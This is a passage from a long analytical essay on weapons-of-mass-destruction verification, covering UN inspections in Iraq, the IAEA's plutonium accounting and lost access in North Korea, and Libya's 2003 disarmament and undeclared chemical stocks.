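The balance could reveal that the programme existed but not how large it was. The amount of agent a kilogram of powder yields depends on the recipe and the skill of the staff, and some batches fail. Iraq eventually admitted to 30,000 litres of concentrated agents. A 2004 congressional report, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, cites UNSCOM's estimate that Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it claimed. By 1999 UNSCOM had given up on a full biological balance because it had no firm figure for either side of it.

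### Hussein Kamel's defection

Until that August, UNSCOM was fairly satisfied with everything except Iraq's biological programme. According to the summary *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM had reported in June that Iraq had disposed of the essential parts of its missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining doubts did not seem to be due to concealment.

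On 7 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan after a family quarrel and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. The Iraqi government was not sure what he would reveal, so it decided to make its own disclosures first. Officials packed documents, microfiches, videotapes and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Iraq now admitted the crash programme of 1990 and blamed Kamel for hiding everything. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, deployed them for use.

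The CIA judged years later that Iraq had released the chicken farm documents in a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, the documents forced UNSCOM to withdraw favourable findings it had already given the Security Council, and it stopped taking Iraqi declarations at face value. Western analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things and confessed only when caught.

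Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. They had no way to check this, and the interview stayed confidential until early 2003. Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as a reason to trust defectors more than inspections.

### Inspectors and spies

After the defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things as well as what it had hidden. This led inspectors to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Organization, which had run the concealment and also protected Saddam's life. The United States was meanwhile supporting plots to overthrow him.

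UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff and equipment, including American U-2 spy planes. With foreign help, it also listened to Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to learn how officials moved documents before a search. Such recordings could also help someone plan a coup. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera system without telling UNSCOM.

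Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August 1998. It backed down in November under threat of attack, but UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, reported in mid-December that it was still obstructing his teams. Butler withdrew the inspectors on 16 December after an American warning, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. Many later accounts wrongly say that Iraq expelled the inspectors in 1998, although it had made their work impossible.

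The choice of targets did not ease Iraqi suspicions. William Arkin, an American military analyst, counted 100 targets, of which only 13 were linked to chemical or biological weapons or missiles, while 49 were part of the regime's own apparatus, including palaces and the security services.

### UNMOVIC's sixteen weeks

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return.

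Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, as the United States prepared for war. On 8 November the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm and 30 days to submit a complete declaration. Inspectors could go anywhere immediately, including the palaces, and could freeze all movement around a site. They could also interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, abroad if necessary. False statements in the declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations.

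Iraq's declaration, about 12,000 pages long, said that the country had no banned weapons. This was essentially true, but Blix found little new evidence in the declaration to settle the old questions.

Inspections began on 27 November 2002 and ended when the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003. In those sixteen weeks UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had not visited before. The IAEA had made another 218 inspections by 7 March. Access was generally prompt, and inspectors entered a presidential palace within the first week. Interviews went less well, because many scientists insisted on bringing a witness or a tape recorder.

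UNMOVIC found fewer than twenty empty chemical warheads for short-range rockets. It also ruled that the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown up to 183 km in tests, broke the 150 km limit. It supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles before it had to leave. Blix later said that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, and that none of what they found there was a banned weapon.

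On 6 March UNMOVIC completed a list of unresolved issues in 29 groups, with suggestions for what Iraq could do about each. Questions about the growth medium remained. Blix had told the Council in January that Iraq's latest declaration left out some 650 kg of it, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The March list contained a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived.

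Some of the old gaps in the accounting were closing. Iraqi workers dug up bomb fragments, and by the end of its inspections UNMOVIC could account for 128 of the 157 R-400 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents. Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

The IAEA came much closer to answering the nuclear question. American officials had two main pieces of evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors visited the rocket factory, checked the purchasing records and questioned the engineers. The tubes had the right diameter for an 81 mm rocket that Iraq had been copying for years, but would have needed extensive reworking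 for a centrifuge. ElBaradei told the Council that nothing pointed to any use except rockets.

The other evidence was a set of documents about a sale of uranium from Niger. The United States gave them to the IAEA in February 2003, and the agency soon established that they were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

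The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with more than a thousand staff, who could examine captured archives and question imprisoned officials. Kay, who led it at first, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy head, took over and reported that autumn.

The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and its ability to restart the programme had decayed since. The aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were for rockets. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the group found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq had probably destroyed its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992.

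Some findings counted against Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged that Saddam wanted to revive his programmes once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. It also concluded that Iraq had kept the expertise and equipment for research on biological agents until the invasion. Iraq's accounts of its old weapons were incomplete too. Between 2004 and 2011 American troops came across roughly 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s, which the Iraqi army appears to have lost or forgotten.

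Rihab Taha, who had directed Iraq's biological weapons laboratory, told her American interrogators that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of him to admit where. Their silence explains part of the gap in Iraq's anthrax accounts that worried Blix in 2003.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq was trapped by its early lies. Each new admission about the past made Iraq look more deceitful and made sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. By 2002, a new confession could have strengthened the case for war. Jafar came to the same view, writing that "one cover-up led to another" (quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, 2020).

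Her second point is that Saddam's government had poor control over its own officials. When the leadership finally ordered full cooperation, many officials did not believe the order, and ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate. Some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Senior officials did not even believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no WMD. Taha's silence about the anthrax and the reaction to the chicken farm documents both fit this account well.

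Koblentz puts more weight on *regime security*, arguing that Iraq blocked inspectors in the late 1990s to protect Saddam from assassination and coups. The best evidence is that almost all the obstructed visits involved palaces, security offices or similar sites. The IAEA's team, which had less interest in such places, reported good cooperation in 1998. This is the transparency-security trade-off with a ruler's life at stake. Regime security doesn't explain why Iraq lied in 1991, when it was hiding weapons programmes. It also explains little about 2002 and 2003, when inspectors entered the palaces but the paperwork was still missing.

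Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much and Washington too little. Iraq would give up its secrets only if it expected something in return, and American leaders could not credibly promise to lift sanctions. When Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, it hoped for immediate relief and got none. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. The next year Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Ekéus later said that lifting sanctions had been "politically untenable for the American leadership".

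The recordings of Saddam's meetings support Pauly's theory. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1998 he assured them that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The theory explains the start and end of this period less well. Iraq began cheating in April 1991, before it had any experience of broken promises. Pauly concedes that the theory cannot explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had less reason than ever to expect a reward.

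After the war, many American officials preferred another explanation, that Saddam had bluffed to deter Iran. He encouraged this view in 2004, when he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out. But he was a prisoner by then and had an obvious interest in appearing to have had a strategy. Pauly found no new support for the idea in the Iraqi records. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public insistence that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

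Iraq's conduct in 1991 looks like ordinary cheating by a government that expected the inspections to last a few months. After 1995, the damage from that cheating, fear for Saddam's safety and the lack of any believable reward all made it harder to prove that Iraq had disarmed, but the records do not show how much each one mattered.

### Whether the inspections disarmed Iraq

UN inspections largely disarmed Iraq. By the Commonwealth Institute's tally, they destroyed more than 38,500 filled and empty chemical munitions, 760 tons of chemical agents and over 3,300 tons of the chemicals used to make those agents. They also demolished the main bomb design site, at Al Atheer, and the anthrax plant at Al Hakam. Iraqi soldiers destroyed many other weapons themselves because inspectors were coming.

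Sanctions also contributed to Iraq's disarmament, but their effect is hard to separate from that of inspections because Iraq faced both until December 1998. For the next four years, Iraq was under sanctions without inspectors. It did not rebuild its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although it did develop missiles that exceeded the range limit. Once inspectors had done most of the destruction, sanctions and the fear of being bombed seem to have been enough to stop Iraq from starting again, at least for those four years.

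### Whether they could have shown it

In the nuclear case, inspectors very nearly proved that Iraq had disarmed. Uranium plants are large, the IAEA had reconstructed the old programme in detail, and by March 2003 the agency had checked the specific claims that Iraq was reviving the programme.

A full accounting of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was impossible after the summer of 1991, because inspectors could dig up more fragments but could not recover documents that Iraq had burned. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that enough inspectors, watching every possible site, could have satisfied the United States. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose rulers were dead, in hiding or in custody, and Taha talked about the anthrax after Saddam had fallen. Permanent inspections at every possible site might well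 have shown that Iraq was making no new weapons, but they could not have established what had happened to all the old ones.

American intelligence agencies also assumed that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons and hiding them well, so a failed search did little to change their minds. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that the weapons exist and thinks inspectors would miss them nine times out of ten (the numbers are invented). If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be 89 percent sure. If the official thought inspectors would miss them only two times out of ten, the same result should lower that figure to 64 percent. After the chicken farm, many officials in Washington reasoned as in the first case.

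### Whether proof would have prevented the war

Whether proof of disarmament could have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts scholars into two camps. One holds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons reaching terrorists, while the other holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance and used the weapons as a pretext. If the first camp is right, proof could have removed the main reason for war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, defend a version of the first view, arguing that the chief aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

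Their version does not explain March 2003 well. The inspectors had done more to discredit the nuclear claims than any others, and it made no visible difference. Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong. The administration's timetable also left no room for the months Blix said he needed, because the Pentagon did not want to keep its troops waiting in Kuwait into the summer heat.

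President Bush's reported remarks also suggest that proof of disarmament would probably not have stopped the United States by 2003. Pauly quotes him telling a group of senators in March 2002 that "we're taking him out". The final American ultimatum, on 17 March 2003, demanded that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours, and Bush was saying in private that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Proof might still have kept Britain out, because Tony Blair's government had rested its legal case on disarmament. It might also have mattered if it had come in the late 1990s, before the September 11 attacks and before the troops were in place.

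## North Korea: a false declaration detected, then inspectors expelled

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992, less than a year after inspectors photographed the parts of Iraq's calutrons. The agency had missed Iraq's enrichment research, so it also checked whether North Korea's declaration was complete. By July it had evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it has never been able to establish how much plutonium North Korea left out.

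North Korea's main nuclear centre is at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. In 1992 it had a small reactor of a type well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium, and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. The plant was in a building 180 metres long that officials called the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that officials said they had used it only once, in the spring of 1990, to extract about 100 g of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. That is about one-eightieth of a significant quantity.

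### Dating the plutonium

Inspectors can work out when somebody purified a sample of plutonium. Reactors make several isotopes of it, and one of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since purification. After one year, 95.3 percent of the plutonium-241 is left and 4.7 percent has become americium, which gives a ratio of 0.05. Americium also decays, but too slowly to matter here. The table shows calculated values, not the agency's measurements.

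| Years since purification | Ratio | Year of purification, for a sample analysed in mid-1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1991 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1990 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1989 |

The inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the freshly purified plutonium. If there had been only one campaign, in 1990, every wipe should have given a ratio of about 0.10. Albright reports that the results instead pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

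Having several samples mattered because an equal mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 would have had a ratio of about 0.10, which matches North Korea's story. Contamination could not easily explain the results. Leftover americium, or traces of much older plutonium, would make a sample look older than it was, so it might account for a reading of 1989, but it could not make plutonium from 1990 look as if it dated from 1991.

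The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste from making it. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should show the same share, but these did not. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like "two gloves which don't match", according to the text published by the IAEA (1993). There had to be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium.

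North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not those in the glove boxes.

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing, because a wipe gives the same ratios whether the workers handled a gram or a kilogram. If the extra plutonium came from a research reactor, it was at most a few tens of grams. If it came from the Yongbyon reactor, it could have been several kilograms. American intelligence knew that the Yongbyon reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. At roughly 0.28 kg of plutonium per tonne, half the fuel would have contained 7 kg and all of it 14 kg. Albright concluded that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough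 for one or perhaps two bombs. North Korea insisted that almost all the original fuel was still in the reactor.

### Two hidden waste sites

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Ten kilograms would leave 2,000 cubic metres, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

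In the autumn of 1992, the United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon where that waste might be. One was an outdoor site with the layout of a nuclear waste store, much like one the agency knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later pictures showed workers covering it with earth and planting trees. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed that it had two storeys, and that trenches which might have held pipes ran to it from the laboratory. Someone later piled earth around the lower storey. Two IAEA officials had visited the building that September, before the agency had the pictures. They saw a one-storey military store and had no equipment that could detect a basement.

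North Korea had earlier invited the agency to visit any site it liked, but now refused to let inspectors return to the building or take samples. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both places. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a third party.

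The second objection was reasonable in principle, since a hostile government could use such tips to steer inspectors towards any base it wanted to see. In this case, though, the agency already had questions from its own samples before the pictures arrived. The agency also offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets, as long as it could still take samples.

On 25 February the Board of Governors called access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors away from the two sites.

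### Why special inspections stayed rare

No later request for a special inspection is publicly known. The only earlier one, in Romania in 1992, was easy because the new government wanted the agency to look into experiments under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

While strengthening safeguards after Iraq, the Board had already decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". Olli Heinonen, the agency's former head of safeguards, argues in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that people misread this phrase. He takes it to mean that the need should seldom arise, because most states comply, but that the agency should act when it does. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) blames the North Korean crisis for making the agency hesitant to request special inspections, even where a request was "certainly deserved".

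That hesitation is understandable, because a state that refuses a formal request may also stop routine inspections, and a veto in the Security Council may block any penalty. Inspectors can often get what they need by asking less formally, as they did in South Korea and Libya.

In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that was probably a secret reactor. Inspectors later found uranium particles at the site, and Syria then refused them further access. In 2010 Heinonen's successor, Herman Nackaerts, said he wanted to "lower the threshold" for special inspections (Mail & Guardian, *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'*, 2010). The agency still didn't request one in Syria, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 2011 without one. By then the agency had less to lose from a refusal there than in most countries, so Syria is the best evidence that the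 agency had become too cautious.

### Losing the evidence in the fuel

Inspectors could also check North Korea's story against the fuel in the Yongbyon reactor. If the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986, its irradiation should reflect eight years of operation. Fuel near the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge, so the inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions.

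In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel rods from the reactor without letting IAEA inspectors choose any to measure. It had told the agency that the job would take two months, but it sped up the work by using a second machine and running around the clock. By 2 June the inspectors could no longer select rods from known positions in the reactor. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead, but the agency refused because nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been.

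The United States then sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments negotiated.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would stop operating the reactor and the separation plant, and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

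IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and monitored the frozen plants with seals and cameras. American specialists helped pack the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods into sealed canisters. Checking that the plants stayed shut was much easier than reconstructing their past operation, because any movement at a closed plant would have been suspicious. Nobody has shown that North Korea restarted any of the frozen plants before December 2002.

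The agreement put off the question of past plutonium. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration until much of the first light-water reactor was complete, but had to do so before receiving the reactor's key nuclear parts. Earlier in 1994 the agency had told its members that it could not accept links between the scope of its inspections and political talks with a third party, but it now had to work with one.

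Construction ran years late. The agency expected the verification to take three or four years, and by 2002 the Bush administration wanted it to begin. That October, American officials accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium. They said officials in Pyongyang had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the NPT.

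North Korea then separated the plutonium from the stored rods. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned that restoring the situation of late 2002 might be impossible, depending on what the country had done while the inspectors were away. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

### The return of inspectors and the dispute over samples

Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, which the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States had agreed on in talks. North Korea also promised a full declaration. In May 2008 it handed American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records. The Washington Post reported that analysts had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages.

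North Korea declared nearly 31 kg of separated plutonium, according to Global Security Newswire (2008). Records alone could not confirm this figure, but samples might have. Neutrons slowly change trace impurities in a reactor's graphite, so specialists can use a graphite sample to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. Waste samples would have helped settle the questions left from 1992.

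The United States asked for a written protocol covering samples and visits to undeclared sites. In October 2008 American negotiators said they had an understanding on both, and Washington removed North Korea from its list of states that sponsor terrorism. The following month North Korea denied having agreed to samples and said it would accept site visits, documents and interviews. This was probably partly because of its experience in 1992, when a few wipe samples had done it far more harm than interviews and documents. Talks in December ended without a protocol.

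In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea quit the talks and expelled the inspectors, who have not been back.

### Watching from outside

The IAEA now relies on satellite images and on what North Korea publishes. The images show new buildings clearly, and warm water flowing from a reactor suggests that it is running. Centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, are harder to find because they fit inside ordinary buildings. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Outside analysts had not publicly identified the hall, which was in a fuel plant where inspectors had worked until the previous year.

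The agency's latest annual report, dated 28 August 2026, identifies a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reports that analysts matched state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un in June with satellite images taken during construction. They estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). The agency also found signs that an annex to another enrichment plant, at Kangson, had been operating since January. In November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a further extension to the first Yongbyon plant looked complete from the outside, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

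The agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade held, how well they worked or how much of the time they ran, as Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) notes. These uncertainties multiply, so if the highest plausible value for each were twice the lowest, the highest estimate of the plant's output would be eight times the lowest. The amount of plutonium from North Korea's newer light-water reactor is also uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) says only that the reactor may have produced several kilograms.

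In April 2026 Grossi cited an estimate that North Korea had "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). He could not have checked this figure the way his predecessors checked South Africa's uranium. North Korea shows no interest in allowing such a check, and says it learned from the fall of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi not to disarm. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, has called the country's nuclear status "absolute", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

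### Was the freeze worth its gaps?

The case for the 1994 freeze rests mainly on the plutonium that North Korea did not make. Albright had projected about 5 kg a year from the small reactor and 40 kg a year from the smaller of the two under construction, once it was fully running. If that unfinished reactor had started in 1997, an optimistic date, it and the small reactor would on his figures have produced about 240 kg between the end of 1994 and the end of 2002, enough for nearly 50 bombs. The small reactor alone would have made 40 kg. Neither of the unfinished reactors ever ran, so part of the benefit outlasted the agreement.

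Critics objected that North Korea had hidden plutonium and refused an inspection, yet received oil and a promise of two light-water reactors. It also kept the spent fuel, which contained perhaps 25 kg of plutonium, and could threaten to use it whenever talks went badly. Some critics added that the new reactors would also make plutonium. They would have made about 500 kg a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, but North Korea would have had to modify its separation plant extensively to extract it.

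The freeze was still the better choice in 1994. Insisting that North Korea account for 6 to 13 kg of plutonium would have risked the production of far more, and Washington lacked the votes for sanctions. The most serious gap was the spent fuel, which North Korea could use to undo much of the agreement's benefit within months. The agreement was also a weak check on enrichment, since the inspectors had no agreed way to search beyond the plants they were monitoring.

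The criticism that the United States rewarded concealment fits 2008 better. North Korea had already tested a bomb by then, and the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism before getting any written commitment on sampling.

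## Libya: dismantlement by agreement and the stockpile left out

In March 2003, Libya told Britain that it wanted to discuss its banned weapons. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had a stock of mustard agent and was buying uranium enrichment equipment from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. He renounced both programmes that December, and by the following spring American and British teams had removed nearly all the enrichment equipment with Libyan help. But he kept some chemical weapons, which inspectors learned of only after the 2011 revolution.

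### Nine months of secret talks

Libya wanted to end its isolation. The United States had imposed sanctions in 1986, and the UN added its own in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that Libya approached the Clinton administration in the late 1990s and handed over two suspects in the bombing. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, but the American sanctions remained.

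*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) describes the 2003 talks in detail. Tobey served on President Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials but no Libyans, so the account mostly reflects one side's view.

Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, made the approach through MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Bush and Tony Blair sent Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British counterpart to find out whether Libya was serious. In April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. But he wanted a gesture of good faith first and did not mention verification. Kappes refused to offer anything until the United States could check what Libya had given up.

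Meetings in May and August made no progress on this point. In September, Gaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He said he wanted to "clean the file" but became agitated at the suggestion of inspections. He allowed that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

### The seizure of the BBC China

On 3 October 2003, the United States, with German and Italian help, had the German-flagged ship BBC China diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Five of its containers held thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, listed as "used machine parts". Four days later, a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that the people who had ordered the parts knew nothing of the talks, and finally agreed to admit a team of American and British experts.

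The team spent ten days in Libya and left convinced that the Libyans were still hiding much of the nuclear programme. Kappes confronted them with more evidence in late November. During a second visit in early December, the Libyans admitted having a nuclear weapons programme, 25 tons of mustard agent and weapon design documents from Khan. In London on 16 December, negotiators needed six hours to get them to agree to a statement on each type of weapon. Libya's foreign minister announced the renunciation on 19 December.

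Explanations for this outcome differed. According to the Arms Control Association, John Bolton, the State Department's top arms control official, told Congress that Libya agreed to admit inspectors only after the seizure. Vice President Cheney credited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, did not think an invasion had been necessary. *2011 Libyan Disclosures* notes that Indyk described a Libyan offer from 1999 and former senator Gary Hart described one from 1992.

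The seizure probably explains why Libya let the experts in, but it cannot explain why Libya made its offer, which came more than six months earlier. Until October, Gaddafi could hope to end the sanctions without revealing much, but the seizure showed him that the other side had already discovered a good part of the programme. Even then, a full admission took two more months and more evidence. The effect of the Iraq war is harder to judge, because Libya made its approach just as the invasion was starting but had wanted a deal for years.

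Officials also disagreed about how much the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new American-led arrangement for stopping such shipments, had contributed to the seizure. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said the initiative had stopped the ship. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that it had "almost nothing to do with" the seizure. Tobey thinks the three governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the initiative made it easier.

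### Who was in charge

The IAEA regarded checking Libya's nuclear programme as its job under the NPT. Bush administration officials wanted American and British experts to lead because their governments had negotiated the deal, according to the Southeast Missourian. The IAEA also said Libya was nowhere near building a weapon, while Washington and London thought it was further along. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) called this the third row between Washington and the agency in less than a year, after Iraq and Iran.

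In Vienna on 19 January 2004, the IAEA, the United States and Britain agreed that the agency would verify Libya's nuclear programme and the two governments would move equipment and material out of the country. This division made sense because the agency had the legal authority, while the governments had the aircraft needed for the removal. The weapon designs also left Libya, but stayed under IAEA seal.

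In January an American transport plane flew out about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges enrich), the most important centrifuge parts, and guidance sets for Scud-C missiles. By the time of *Senate Hearing 108-496*, more than 55,000 pounds of equipment and documents had reached Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In March a ship took the bulkier items, including the remaining centrifuge parts, a uranium conversion plant and the missiles.

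Donald Mahley, the American who ran the operation on the ground, said that his hosts took his teams wherever they asked to go, usually at once, and contrasted this with UNSCOM's experience in Iraq. On 10 March the IAEA's Board found that Libya had violated its safeguards agreement. The Board reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for putting things right, according to a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2004). It had also reported North Korea to the Council, but without such praise. Libya had hidden a nuclear programme for two decades but was now giving it up.

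### What the IAEA could confirm

Libya had never run an enrichment plant, so inspectors did not have to estimate a plant's past output as they had in South Africa. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes a programme that bought much more than it could use. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of Khan's more advanced type, but none of the rotating parts arrived. It got one of the simpler machines to work in October 2000, then started building cascades but never finished one. The agency found no sign that anyone had worked on the weapon designs.

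The two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contained about 1,350 kg of natural uranium, including less than 10 kg of uranium-235. That is well below one significant quantity, even if Libya could have extracted all of it. But Libya had also discussed buying 20 tonnes, which would have contained about 96 kg of uranium-235. The inspectors therefore questioned Libyan officials and members of Khan's network, whose accounts indicated that only the two tonnes had arrived.

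The agency called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if the available evidence supported the statement, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. Libya said that the particles of highly enriched uranium on its equipment were there when the equipment arrived. Analysis of centrifuge parts that Pakistan sent the agency in 2005 supported this, so the agency called the explanation "consistent". The agency's overall conclusion about the Libyan programme was only "not inconsistent", because Libya had kept few records.

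Although Libya cooperated, the history it gave the agency in December 2003 omitted its early dealings with Khan, who had first offered it centrifuges in 1984. Inspectors learned of these contacts in 2007 from members of his network. The history also left out designs for a plant that could have separated about 10 kg of plutonium a year. Libya showed the inspectors two boxes of these designs on microfiche, but the numbering suggested there had been more boxes. The agency found no trace of the plant itself.

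### The chemical weapons Libya kept

When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, it declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of chemicals for making such agents, 3,563 empty bombs and three former production plants. American and British teams supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 of the bombs, mostly with bulldozers. Libya began destroying the mustard agent in October 2010 and had destroyed about 13.5 tonnes when a heating unit failed in February 2011, at about the same time as the uprising against Gaddafi began.

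That autumn the new government announced that it had found more chemical weapons. *2011 Libyan Disclosures* lists several hundred munitions loaded with mustard agent, and a few hundred kilograms of agent in plastic containers, at two sites that Gaddafi had never declared. The news startled many observers, according to *Disarming Libya* (Busch and Pilat, 2013).

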